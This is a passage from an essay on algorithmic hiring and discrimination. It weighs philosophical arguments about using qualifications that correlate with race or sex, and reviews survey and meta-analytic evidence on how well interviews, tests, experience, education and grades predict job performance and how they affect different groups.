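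*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) answers the objection while accepting that race is socially constructed. It models race as a high-level variable made up of lower-level constituents, somewhat as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. Nobody can intervene on race without intervening on its constituents, but race can still have effects that a causal model can represent. This seems to support the claim that race affects hiring overall, but it is less clear that it supports splitting that effect into separate routes. If field of study is a constituent of sex, for example, the model rules out changing sex while holding field of study fixed.

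Kilbertus and colleagues accept that interventions on sex or race are hard even to imagine, so they intervene on proxies instead. An experimenter can change the name on a résumé without deciding what race is. The result shows how a tool responds to a name, which is narrower than an effect of race but still usable. The correction for inflated weights also withstands the criticism fairly well, since Grabowicz and colleagues make no assumption about how the protected characteristic relates to the other features. But the correction still requires a model in which the group has its own weight, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend their criticism to statistical methods that "adjust for" correlated features.

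Their argument does not give an employer a rule. They say that not every practice that acts on sex is wrongful, and that we need a moral theory to identify the ones that are. In the pool of 200, 23 of the 50 skilled people in A get a recommendation and 15 of the 50 in B do, and we can see this without imagining anyone in a different group. Whether the employer owes the 35 skilled members of B who are not recommended a better test, and at what expense, is a moral question.

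## Moral arguments for and against using relevant but correlated features

An employer who ignores a relevant qualification may hire someone who does the job badly, but insisting on it may shut out people who never had a fair chance to get it. Philosophers were arguing about this conflict long before employers used hiring software, so most of their examples concern hiring in general.

Four features show where the arguments lead to different answers: a coding test for a programming job, a degree from an elite college, a minimum of ten years' experience, and a career gap. An employer could defend all four as relevant. All four can also differ between groups, but for different reasons.

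### Three sources of correlation

A qualification can correlate with group membership for at least three reasons:

- **A real difference in job skill.** Fewer people in one group can currently do the work, and the feature records this correctly.
- **Unequal access to the credential.** Both groups can do the work equally well, but one has had less chance to get the degree or job title that employers look for.
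- **Biased measurement.** The data understate what members of one group can do, for example because managers give women lower ratings for the same work.

Hellman's *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020) describes biased measurement as "accuracy-affecting" injustice, because removing it would make the data more accurate. Other injustices leave the data accurate. Her example is Aliyah, who went to a school in a poor neighbourhood that received an unjustly small share of resources, and who lacks the skills that many employers want. A low test score may accurately reflect Aliyah's skills. A "real" difference in skill is therefore one that would show up at work, whether or not it is natural or permanent.

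Degrees are harder to classify because an accurate record of who graduated can still mislead an employer about who can do the job. In the imaginary pool of 200 applicants, lacking a degree is much weaker evidence against someone from group B than against someone from group A.

An employer can partly separate the three sources by tracking how well the people it hires do the job. If hires from B do better work than hires from A who had the same test score, the test probably understated B's ability. If they do equally well, the gap in scores probably reflects skill. This check fails when supervisors' ratings are biased too, and it covers only people who got the job.

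### Competent work and the claims of applicants

The simplest argument for using relevant features appeals to everyone who depends on the work:

1. The public benefits when competent people do a job.
2. Relevant features help employers to find competent people.
3. Employers therefore have good reason to use these features, even when they correlate with group membership.

The philosopher Alan Goldman held a version of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meritocracy*, he argued in 1977 that society has a right to the better results of hiring on merit, and that the best applicant deserves the job partly for that reason.

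Daniels (1996), in *Merit and meritocracy*, asks in what sense being better at a job gives someone a claim to it. He bases such claims on productivity, so being the better candidate for a job is not always enough to have a claim to it. Suppose that Ann would produce 10 units a day as an analyst or 9 in customer support, while Ben would produce 9 as an analyst or 5 in support. Together they would produce 18 units if Ben became the analyst and Ann did support, but only 15 the other way round. Productivity therefore favours making Ben the analyst, even though Ann would be better at that job.

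The public's interest in using a feature also depends on the alternatives. If a short test identified skilled people better than a degree at a similar cost, the same argument would support using the test instead.

Prejudice can also affect output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) imagines two applicants to a widget factory, Daryl and John. Daryl is more skilled and more careful, but the factory is full of racists who dislike his race, so he would make fewer widgets there than John. John is the better choice on productivity alone, and a model trained on past output would favour him too. Anyone who still thinks Daryl is the better candidate needs an idea of merit based on more than results.

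David Miller and George Sher offer one, in which hiring on merit is something that employers owe to applicants. Miller's argument has roughly this form:

1. People should receive rewards in proportion to what they contribute.
2. Hiring the best-qualified applicant usually brings rewards and contributions closest together.
3. An employer who passes over that applicant prevents her from earning what her contribution would have deserved, and so wrongs her.

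Sher argues that employers who choose on merit show respect for all applicants, including those they reject, by treating them as people whose actions can make a difference in the world.

The usual objection to the argument from desert is that talent depends on luck. John Rawls denied that anyone deserves rewards for talents that come from fortunate genes or a fortunate family. Some defenders of merit partly accept this. Thomas Mulligan, for example, holds that the best applicant deserves the job only if people have had equal opportunities to become good at it. On this view, the argument from desert is weakest where employers most need it, when the groups had unequal schooling.

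The applicant's claim to be judged on what they can do also counts against rejecting them because of what people with similar résumés can do on average. The 25 skilled members of B without degrees can therefore make the same complaint as Miller. His argument supports using an accurate software test, but it counts against relying on a crude credential such as a degree.

Libertarians hold that owners may hire whomever they like, so in their view employers may use a feature whether or not it is relevant to the job. But this position would permit a whites-only rule as well as a college requirement, so it does not explain why relevance should make a feature fair.

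### Whether one employer must make up for unequal schools

Employers can also reply that they did not run Aliyah's school and cannot redo her education. A company that hired less skilled people for the sake of justice would bear a cost that its competitors avoided. If people have no duty to pay for remedying wrongs they did not commit, then governments should improve the schools, and employers may judge applicants by the skills they have now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar view to supporters of meritocracy, who generally accept that racial injustice exists but want to strengthen equal opportunity instead of giving preference in hiring.

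Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, gives this position some support. He argues that losing out on one benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. A government could in principle make up for lost jobs with training or money. If it does neither, the condition is not met, and Aliyah has lost the job without compensation.

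The argument about competition also has an answer. Hellman discusses life insurers that charge victims of domestic abuse more because they are more likely to die. An insurer that stopped doing this might lose customers to its rivals, but a law that bound every insurer would remove that problem, and many American states have passed one. A general rule for employers could spread the cost in the same way, so the argument is better as a defence of a single employer than as an objection to regulation.

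In *Indirect Discrimination*, Moreau distinguishes culpability for discrimination from responsibility for the cost of rectifying it, and holds that those who discriminate indirectly are in many cases responsible for that cost. An employer who shows that it did not cause a gap in skills has answered the charge of blame, but may still be responsible for the cost.

The defence also assumes that the difference arose before the applicant met any employer. That may be true of schooling, but employers decide who gets experience, and they choose tests that may measure people badly.

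### Unequal opportunity and compounded injustice

A footrace is unfair if some runners have a head start, even if the medal goes to whoever finishes first. Lyndon Johnson made this comparison in a 1965 speech, and philosophers have repeated it since. Formal equality of opportunity requires only that jobs go to the best-qualified applicants. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, as quoted in *Dilemmas of Rawlsian Opportunity*, also requires that people with the same ability and willingness to use it "should have the same prospects of success", whatever their social starting point. If many equally talented people went to worse schools, choosing the best-qualified applicant does not make the result fair by this standard.

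The best reply is that this conclusion concerns the whole process by which people gain their skills, while an employer only judges the skills they end up with. Rawls was writing about the design of society's main institutions, and the natural remedies are better schools and taxes on inheritance. So an employer can accept his argument and still hire the stronger programmer.

John Roemer's *Equality of Opportunity* (1998) allows for unequal starts by dividing people into types who share the same circumstances and comparing each person's effort with that of others of the same type. Suppose a woman with six years in a trade has more experience than 80% of the women in it, and a man with eight years has more experience than 60% of the men. On this approach she has made more of her circumstances, although he has more experience. This seems a good way to award places on a training course, but it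 is a poor way to choose a surgeon, because a patient needs someone who can operate well now. A hiring tool would also need to know each applicant's sex to make the comparison.

Hellman criticises the employer's decision itself. Applied to Aliyah, the argument is:

1. An injustice left Aliyah without the skills that employers want.
2. An employer who rejects her for lacking them acts on an effect of that injustice and makes her worse off.
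3. There is a moral reason against worsening the harm of an injustice in this way.
4. The employer therefore has a moral reason not to reject her.

Hellman calls this compounding injustice. Employers' reason to avoid it is not always decisive, since they also have good reasons to want skilled workers. She accepts that this reason may help only applicants who fall slightly short of their competitors. It applies even when employers are not certain that injustice caused the gap, but it weakens as that explanation becomes less likely.

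Replacing a feature affected by discrimination with another feature may not avoid the problem. Hellman describes a lender that stops using income because job discrimination has lowered black applicants' incomes, and uses credit history, health and marital status instead. The same discrimination may have affected all three. An employer who replaced degrees with internships could make the same mistake.

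Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that the history of a disadvantage matters this much. He imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about black candidates. She has suffered little of the injustice behind the generalisation, so rejecting her compounds almost none of it, yet the rejection seems wrong for much the same reason as in the other cases. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, argues that most of our intuitions here are explained by a different duty, not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off. On that view, the reason against rejecting Aliyah is that she is unjustly badly off and rejection would add to it, whether or not her schooling caused her low score.

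Eidelson prefers an argument based on future consequences. He argues that inequality along lines of race or sex is especially harmful, partly because it feeds stereotypes and gives people less reason to invest in skills that employers may overlook. Accurate selection reproduces this inequality because disadvantaged people have fewer of the relevant skills on average, so there is a reason to limit such selection even when an employer can predict perfectly who would do the job best. Real, imperfect predictions make the inequality worse because disadvantaged people who would perform well, like the skilled members of B who have no degree, tend to look less promising on paper.

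This argument is easier to apply than Hellman's, because an employer can count its hires without investigating anyone's childhood. But it depends on whether a change in hiring would reduce the inequality. Eidelson gives the example of a bank that relaxes its lending rules and leaves the new borrowers bankrupt, and a company that hired people into jobs they soon lost could do similar harm. He also accepts that some people who are just as badly off would get no help, because helping them would not change the pattern. And a company could improve its figures by hiring only the most privileged members of a disadvantaged group. Lippert-Rasmussen objects similarly that group averages don't show how benefits and harms are distributed within a group, while justice concerns individuals.

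### Shared credentials and the definition of merit

Joseph Fishkin's *Bottlenecks* (2014) defines a bottleneck as a narrow place through which people must pass to reach a wide range of opportunities. A job requirement can become one when many employers share it. If nearly every good job requires a particular degree, people who miss the chance to start it at 18 are shut out of almost all of those jobs. This gives society a reason to loosen the requirement or open other routes, even if each employer's use of the degree makes sense on its own.

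Suppose ten employers each reject 60% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, an applicant has about a 0.6% chance of being rejected by all ten. If all ten apply the same rule, the chance is 60%.

Employers can answer that none of them created the bottleneck, and that some bottlenecks are worth having, such as requiring surgeons to have a medical degree. The first answer is less convincing when many employers buy the same screening model, because the supplier's choice of weights can then act as a general requirement.

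Elite colleges are the most disputed case. Michael Sandel and Mulligan both think employers give the name of an elite college too much weight, and object that its diploma has become a practical requirement for entering elite professions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sandel blames meritocracy for this, while Mulligan thinks meritocracy would fix it. Mulligan argues that a Harvard education is not markedly better than one at the University of Massachusetts, although it pays far more.

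Iris Marion Young's *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) questions the idea of merit itself. Young argued that most jobs are too complex for a neutral measure of performance, and that the people who choose the measures tend to build in their own values and habits. It follows that an employer cannot show that a criterion is neutral by calling it merit, and that the people it affects should have some say in it. Zuiderveen Borgesius's example of an employer who equates good work with punctuality illustrates her point. Sales work is another example. A friendly saleswoman sells more, and most people would count friendliness as a merit, but a beautiful saleswoman may also sell more, and a white saleswoman may sell more if the customers are racist.

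The best reply to Young's argument is that the job limits what can count as merit. Eidelson, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, takes merit to mean the attributes that serve the purpose for which a position exists. An employer has some freedom to choose that purpose, but much less over which attributes serve it. A bricklayer, for example, has to lay bricks straight. Orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen have a fairly neutral way to judge who plays well. Young's argument is therefore stronger against criteria such as "cultural fit" than against a test that resembles the work.

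### The arguments applied to four features

A good test of software skills has the strongest defence. If it resembles the job and scores people correctly, any gap between groups reflects a difference in current skill, and both the public's interest and the applicant's claim support using it. Hellman's reason against using it still applies, but it is weak when the job is writing code for aircraft controls and stronger when the applicant is a trainee who could catch up in a month. But if a blind programmer fails because the test does not work with a screen reader, the employer has measured the wrong thing and may have lost a good worker. No argument for using relevant features justifies such a test, and the employer should change it.

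Using the name of an elite college as a predictor is harder to defend, because much of its correlation with group membership probably comes from unequal access to those colleges. Applicants from other colleges who are just as good can also fairly object to it. Its main advantage is that employers can check it for free, but that argument is weaker now that software can give every applicant a short test and the alternative is no longer to interview hundreds of people.

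A ten-year minimum for experience can involve all three sources at once. People whom employers kept out of a trade may be less skilled as a result. They may also be equally skilled after six years, in which case the rule measures skill badly. Employers, rather than schools, are responsible for this difference in experience. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, develops her idea from a 1969 case about a seniority system that kept black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. The court prohibited the system, although its reasoning allowed whatever safety and efficiency required. That exception might justify requiring ten years of experience for an airline captain, but probably not for an office manager.

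The same minimum experience requirement also excludes younger people, but the moral objection is weaker in their case. A 30-year-old who falls short has usually suffered no injustice and may well meet the requirement at 40, whereas a woman whom employers turned away at 20 will still be behind at 40. The moral difference comes only from this history, since the requirement correlates with a protected characteristic in both cases.

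Career gaps are the least clear case of the four. Skills go out of date, so a gap may indicate a real difference between applicants, but only roughly. Someone who left work because of harassment has a complaint under Hellman's principle. Hellman is less sure that employers must also avoid compounding misfortunes such as cancer, though she does not rule it out. On Lippert-Rasmussen's view, what matters is whether the applicant is now unjustly worse off. Without settling this question, an employer can treat applicants better by testing their current skills, after which the gap adds little information. Simply hiding the gap is riskier, because employers may guess it from other information.

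### What people judge fair to use

For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, a program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. Respondents rated how fair it was to use each of ten features, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated eight properties of each feature, including its relevance, its reliability and whether people could choose to change it. The study is old and concerns bail, so its ratings of particular features do not carry over to hiring, but its method is still useful.

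Among the 196 respondents from an online work platform, 94% thought it fair to use a defendant's own criminal history, 62% the stability of his job and housing, and only 21% his education and behaviour at school. Relevance had by far the strongest effect on these judgements. Each extra point of relevance multiplied the odds that a respondent would call a feature fair by 2.47. Reliability, choice and a causal link to the outcome also raised the odds, while a risk of trapping people in a vicious cycle lowered them.

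Respondents' judgments showed no significant effect of whether membership of a protected group caused the feature or whether using it would harm such groups. This does not show that people are indifferent to discrimination, because none of the ten features stated race or sex, and respondents disagreed especially strongly about which features had these causes or harms. People may also call a feature relevant because they already find it acceptable.

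A single simple formula based on the eight ratings predicted 88% of the fairness judgements in the online sample and 87% in a more representative one. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people weigh the properties similarly and disagree mainly about the facts, especially about causes. If that holds for hiring, evidence about why a qualification differs between groups could settle some of the disagreement.

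Opinions about a feature can also depend on why it is used. The 2021 review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes a study in which respondents generally opposed using race and gender in pretrial risk scores. Support rose substantially once they learned that including these features could improve outcomes for minority groups.

For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people connected with Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal and uses software to suggest candidates to its recruiters. The interviewees were 10 recruiters, 16 other employees, 9 jobseekers and 5 company representatives. The interviewers asked them what fairness in hiring meant, then described a search for an IT manager in which only men appeared near the top of the list. Finally, they asked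 how to check whether a list of 20 candidates was fair.

Most interviewees first said that candidates should have the qualifications the advertisement asked for, and that age, sex and origin should not matter after that. When they had to evaluate a list, many started to compare groups. One view was that if 5 of the 25 qualified people in the database were women, about one in five of those contacted should be a woman. This is close to conditional parity, with being qualified as the allowed feature. Only one interviewee fully supported equal quotas.

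The interviewers may have contributed to the change of emphasis, because by then they had offered their own definition of fairness, which was about differences between groups. The sample is also small and comes from one country, and both Kaya and 26 of the 40 interviewees worked for the company under study.

Even so, the interviews show a difficulty that surveys about relevance can miss. One sales employee wanted to count personality as a qualification, and another cultural fit. Staff also described clients who did not want recent graduates, people close to retirement or women with small children. Some of those clients would no doubt have called their preferences relevant to the job. Kaya and Bogers warn that a fairness measure that takes qualifications as given may contribute to unfairness, because men's and women's education and work histories differ for historical reasons. They leave open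 what makes someone qualified and who should decide, though employers can at least test whether a supposed qualification predicts good work.

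## Validation studies of skills, education and experience

Psychologists have been testing whether qualifications predict good work since the early twentieth century, and their results give little support to screening by résumé. Years of experience and years of schooling, which are the easiest qualifications for a program to read, are among the weaker predictors of job performance. Most of the best predictors are structured interviews about the work, tests of job knowledge and work samples, in which applicants do part of the job.

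### Studies of applicants and of current employees

A validation study estimates the validity of a predictor, such as a test or a count of years worked. Ideally, an employer tests everyone who applies, hires people without looking at the scores, waits a year and asks supervisors to rate the new employees. The employer then correlates the scores with the ratings. Psychologists call this a predictive study because it follows applicants into the job. Few employers want to pay for a test and ignore the scores, so in practice the scores often influence who gets hired.

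A concurrent study is quicker because the employer gives the test to its current employees and compares their scores with ratings it already has. But employees have less reason than applicants to try hard or to exaggerate, and they have had time to learn the job. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, estimate that about 80% of the studies in earlier reviews are concurrent.

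Many studies are small, so researchers pool them in a meta-analysis, which averages their correlations and gives larger studies more weight. They then usually make two corrections, because the raw correlation tends to understate how well a predictor would work among applicants.

Analysts first correct for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employees correlate at only about 0.60 on average, so even a perfect test could not match the ratings perfectly. To correct for this, analysts divide the raw correlation between test scores and ratings by the square root of 0.60, which raises a raw validity of 0.20 to 0.26.

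The other correction deals with range restriction. Suppose a company hires only applicants who score at least 80 out of 100 on a test. Its employees' scores then run from 80 to 100, and a study of them has no information about how someone who scored 30 would have done. The correlation among employees is therefore lower than it would be among all applicants. Analysts measure the restriction with a ratio, U, which is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. If the employer hired on the test alone, the correction is

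corrected r = U × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

With r = 0.26 and U = 1.5, the corrected validity is 0.37. The two corrections nearly double the original 0.20, so a mistake in either can change the estimate substantially.

### Why the older estimates were too high

For more than 20 years, the standard summary was a 1998 article by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which has been cited over 6,500 times. It put the validity of general mental ability tests, which measure reasoning with words, numbers and shapes, at 0.51. Many psychologists thought any hiring process should naturally centre on these tests.

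Sackett and colleagues found a mistake in how earlier researchers had corrected for range restriction. Calculating U requires applicants' scores, which concurrent studies don't have, so researchers had applied the average U from predictive studies to all the others. But most people in a concurrent study were hired by some method other than the test, such as an interview, so their test scores vary nearly as much as applicants' scores do. If an employer hired the better half of its applicants on an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test, the spread of test scores would be only about 8% narrower among employees than among applicants. In the example above, the correction for a concurrent study should stop at about 0.26, but the usual method would inflate the result to 0.37.

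The team corrected for range restriction only where it had a sound basis for estimating the restriction. The estimated validity of mental ability tests fell to 0.31, and that of unstructured interviews fell from 0.38 to 0.19.

Newer data lowered the estimated validity of mental ability again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and gives a validity of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after (0.23 in an early version of the analysis). Its researchers suggest the estimate fell because manufacturing jobs dominated the older data, while employers now also judge people on teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on mental ability.

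Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking flawed and misleading because it compares validities corrected for range restriction with uncorrected ones. A predictor could rank lower simply because its validity was not corrected. They also object that the list mixes traits, such as mental ability, with methods, such as interviews, which can measure several traits at once. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these objections are unrelated to the principle of leaving out doubtful corrections.

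The dispute makes the exact order of the best predictors uncertain. It matters little for the weakest predictors, because the correction adds very little to a small correlation. Even with U at 1.5, a validity of 0.07 would rise only to 0.10.

### Validity and group differences compared

The table gives the estimates from the 2023 article for eight predictors. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. In a work sample, applicants do part of the job. An integrity test contains questions about honesty and rule-breaking, and biodata are applicants' scored answers to questions about their past. About one setting in ten has a true validity below the value in the low-end column. The last column gives the standardised difference, d, which is the average score of white people minus that of black people,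 in standard deviations.

| Predictor | Validity, 1998 | Validity, revised | Low end | Black–white d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Biodata with weights from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 (updated to 0.23) | 0.13 | 0.79 |
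| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.49 |

In these averages, higher validity does not consistently go with a larger group difference. Years of experience has one of the lowest validities that Sackett and colleagues report, yet its group difference is more than twice that of the structured interview. An employer who replaced years of experience with a structured interview would expect better workers and a smaller racial gap.

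Employers can also use validity to estimate roughly how much they gain from a predictor. If performance rises steadily with the score, the top tenth of applicants on a structured interview would perform about 0.74 standard deviations better than the average applicant, compared with about 0.12 for the top tenth by years of experience.

The group difference of 0.54 on job knowledge tests comes from current employees, because nobody had published a meta-analysis of applicants. Employers have already selected these people, so the difference among applicants could well be larger. Some of the other differences also come from non-applicants, from mixed groups, or from studies that gave too little information to tell which. Bobko and Roth (2013) warn that estimates of d are subject to many of the same distortions as estimates of validity.

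Validity also varies widely between settings. Structured interviews average 0.42, but the middle 80% of validities run from 0.18 to 0.66. Some employers train their interviewers badly or write poor questions, and studies define performance differently. A supplier that quotes 0.42 for its own interview product has therefore not shown that the product reaches it. A cautious employer might prefer biodata, which have a slightly lower average validity but a higher validity at the low end of their range.

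*What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* (Van Iddekinge, Krivacek and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average validity of these tests at 0.30, well below the earlier estimate of 0.40. Validity was higher for tests about a specific job (0.36) than for tests about a whole occupation (0.21), and it reached 0.47 for tests that employers used to hire or promote people. Job knowledge also fully explained the link between mental ability and performance. This suggests that employers can test experienced applicants on what they know about the work instead of their general ability to learn it.

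### From a standardised difference to an impact ratio

A difference of 0.49 standard deviations is hard to picture, but it converts to an impact ratio under a few assumptions. Suppose that both groups' scores follow a normal curve with the same spread, and that white applicants average 0 and black applicants −d. If the pass mark is c, then

impact ratio = (1 − Φ(c + d)) ÷ (1 − Φ(c))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. A pass mark of 0 passes half of white applicants. With d = 0.49, about 31% of black applicants pass, and the ratio is 31 ÷ 50, or 0.62. A pass mark of 1.28 passes a tenth of white applicants.

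| Predictor | d | Ratio if half of white applicants pass | Ratio if a tenth pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity test | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Structured interview | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Biodata | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Years of experience | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Work sample | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| General mental ability test | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

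When half of white applicants pass, the average scores of two groups can differ by at most about 0.25 standard deviations before the ratio of their pass rates falls below 0.8. When only a tenth pass, the limit is about 0.12. The lower rate is probably closer to how employers use screening software, since a posting that draws 100 people may lead to ten interviews. At that rate, even a structured interview fails the four-fifths rule.

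These ratios are approximations. Years of experience do not follow a normal curve, because many applicants have few years and a few have very many, and the two groups may also differ in spread. The conversion nevertheless shows that a test can closely resemble the work and still produce a low ratio. Work samples have a strong moral defence, but their average group difference implies that black applicants would pass at half the rate of white applicants at the more lenient mark.

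The figures also cover only one comparison between groups, so they do not show how a predictor affects women, older people or people with disabilities. The direction of the group difference can change from one comparison to another.

### Leaving out mental ability tests

For decades, employers believed they had to choose between performance and diversity, because mental ability tests seemed to be the best predictor of performance and also had the largest racial difference in scores. Giving the tests less weight would raise the impact ratio, but the employer would apparently hire worse workers.

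The revised estimates weaken this trade-off. Sackett and colleagues calculated the combined validity of six predictors: mental ability, biodata, conscientiousness, structured interviews, integrity and situational judgement tests, in which applicants say how they would handle a problem at work. Removing mental ability lowered validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones. Among all combinations with the same number of predictors, those with and without mental ability were almost equally valid on average.

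*Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) confirms the result in a fuller analysis. Excluding mental ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity and substantially reduces adverse impact. Reaching an impact ratio of 0.80 still requires giving up some validity, though less than researchers used to think.

Part of the difficulty is that combining predictors can increase a group difference. Suppose an employer gives equal weight to a structured interview (d = 0.23) and biodata (d = 0.33), and the two correlate at 0.2. The difference on the combined score is

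d = (0.23 + 0.33) ÷ √(2 + 2 × 0.2) = 0.36

When two predictors are combined, the group difference in the combined score can be larger than the difference on either predictor alone, because the gaps between the groups add up while high and low scores within each group partly cancel out. A hiring tool that combines hundreds of features, each with a small group difference, can therefore produce a large difference overall.

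Mental ability tests are still useful because they are cheap, ready to use, and predict how well people learn in training, which matters when an employer pays for a long course. Work samples and job knowledge tests make little sense for beginners whom the employer intends to teach. Structured interviews take staff time, so they are hard to use with thousands of applicants. Sackett and colleagues see automated scoring of recorded interviews as one possible solution, which would make the validity of AI scores important for diversity as well as cost.

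### Years of experience

Employers who require a minimum number of years of experience assume that people who have done similar work will do the next job better. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) tested this with 81 samples in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*. Prehire experience correlated at only 0.06 with job performance, across 44 samples and 11,785 people. It correlated at 0.11 with performance in training and not at all with leaving the job.

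When the researchers looked only at experience with similar tasks, jobs or occupations, the correlation with performance was still only 0.07, so irrelevant experience does not explain the weak result. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started, which fits the idea that less experienced people catch up, but few studies had measured this.

In *The Relationship Between Work Experience and Job Performance*, an American Air Force report of research from the mid-1990s, Quinones, Ford and Teachout (2001) found a much higher correlation of 0.27 across 44 results and 25,911 people. Most of the gap between 0.06 and 0.27 probably comes from the kind of experience they counted.

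Nearly 80% of the experience measures recorded time, often the time people had spent in their current job or organisation. One study compared how long garment workers had held their position with their piece-rate earnings, and another compared how long managers had run their restaurant with its profits. Sewing machinists get faster at their particular task, and slow ones may leave, so those with the longest service would perform better for both reasons. Because applicants have spent no time in the job, the figure of 0.27 may help an employer decide whom to promote or keep but is little help in deciding whom to hire.

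The way researchers measured experience also mattered:

| Measure of experience | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Number of times someone has done a task or job | 0.43 |
| Length of time | 0.27 |
| Type of experience | 0.21 |
| At the level of a task | 0.41 |
| At the level of a job | 0.27 |
| At the level of an organisation | 0.16 |

One study in the top row compared the number of starter and generator repairs army mechanics had done with their scores on a practical test. Only about 11% of the results used counts of this kind, so the figure of 0.43 is less certain than the others. It is still plausible, because two people with five years in the same job may have done very different work. Asking mechanics how many engines they had rebuilt might give a hiring tool more information than counting their years of experience, if they answered honestly.

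Experience also correlated more strongly with objective measures, such as output and work samples, than with ratings (0.39 against 0.24). Quinones and colleagues suggest that supervisors judge newcomers by what they expect of newcomers, so a beginner may get the same rating as an average veteran despite doing weaker work. If so, studies that rely on ratings understate what experience contributes. Correcting for this might slightly raise the correlation for experience before hiring, but nobody has shown that it would make a ten-year minimum a good predictor.

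### Schooling, degrees and grades

Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of years of education at 0.10. In 2009, the management researchers Ng and Feldman examined the same question using nearly 300 studies. *Does education level matter?* (2009), a post on a personnel-testing blog, summarises their results. Education correlated at 0.09 with supervisors' ratings and at 0.24 with objective measures of performance. People with more education were more creative (0.25) and less often absent (−0.22), but did no better in training (−0.03).

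Ng and Feldman concluded that education has "quite robust validity" as a screening device and often justifies the higher wages of educated workers. The blogger saw no good support for screening by education in the same numbers, since ability tests and structured interviews screen applicants much better. The blogger's conclusion seems the better guide to hiring whenever an employer can give applicants a short test. Ng and Feldman did not analyse the type of degree, so their figures do not show whether an engineering degree predicts how well an engineer works, or whether knowing that an applicant attended an elite college improves the prediction.

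In three of the six relationships examined by group, education predicted performance better for men than for women, or for white employees than for minority employees. A tool that gives education the same weight for everyone may therefore be less accurate for some groups.

Employers partly use degrees as a sign of mental ability. *Educational attainment as a proxy for cognitive ability in selection* (Berry, Gruys and Sackett, 2006) found that requiring at least one year of college raises the average ability of the remaining applicants, but less efficiently than a test. This may help explain why education predicts performance so weakly. If schooling correlated at 0.5 with mental ability and predicted performance only through it, the validity of schooling would be 0.5 × 0.22 (the validity of mental ability), or 0.11, close to the figures for supervisors' ratings.

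Grades predict performance better than years of schooling do. In *Making the grade?*, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2024) estimated the validity of academic performance at 0.21 for job performance and 0.34 for performance in training. Validity was in the 0.30s and 0.40s for grades in courses closely related to the job, such as practical placements. Official records predicted better than applicants' own reports, and grades predicted better when all the applicants came from the same university or had studied the same subject. A résumé screener usually has the least useful kind of grade data, self-reported averages from many universities and subjects.

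College grades also differ between Black and white students. Roth and Bobko (2000), in *College grade point average as a personnel selection device*, studied 7,498 students at one university in the south-eastern United States. By the final year, white students' average grades were 0.78 standard deviations higher, and a minimum of 3.00, 3.25 or 3.50 out of 4 risked adverse impact. Adjei (2024), in *College GPA in personnel selection*, pooled 39 samples with more than 1.6 million people and found a smaller difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. With a difference that size, a minimum that half of white applicants meet has an impact ratio of 0.55. Roth and Bobko reported that the gap grew during college, but it stayed about the same among 21,597 students in Adjei's data who were tracked for four years.

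Adjei also tested whether employers could increase diversity by using grades instead of mental ability tests. They could, but grades would predict performance less well. Grades also added little once an employer had tested mental ability and conscientiousness. In *Not So Black and White*, women got better grades than men in both ethnic groups, so a minimum grade could favour women while putting black applicants at a disadvantage.

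### Biodata as the older relative of résumé scoring

Psychologists were using data to score people's life histories long before this was called machine learning. A biodata questionnaire asks every applicant the same questions about their past education, work and activities. Psychologists "key" the questionnaire empirically, which means setting its scoring weights from data, by giving it to a large group of employees and comparing the answers of good and poor performers.

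Suppose that 60% of the good performers and 45% of the poor ones had trained a new colleague in their last job. An applicant who answers "yes" to having done this gets a positive weight that reflects the 15-point gap. If equal shares of both groups had played a team sport, that answer gets no weight. The applicant's score is the sum of the weights, as in a simple résumé-scoring model. Some of the gaps will arise by chance, so the psychologist must test the weights on employees whose answers were not used to set them.

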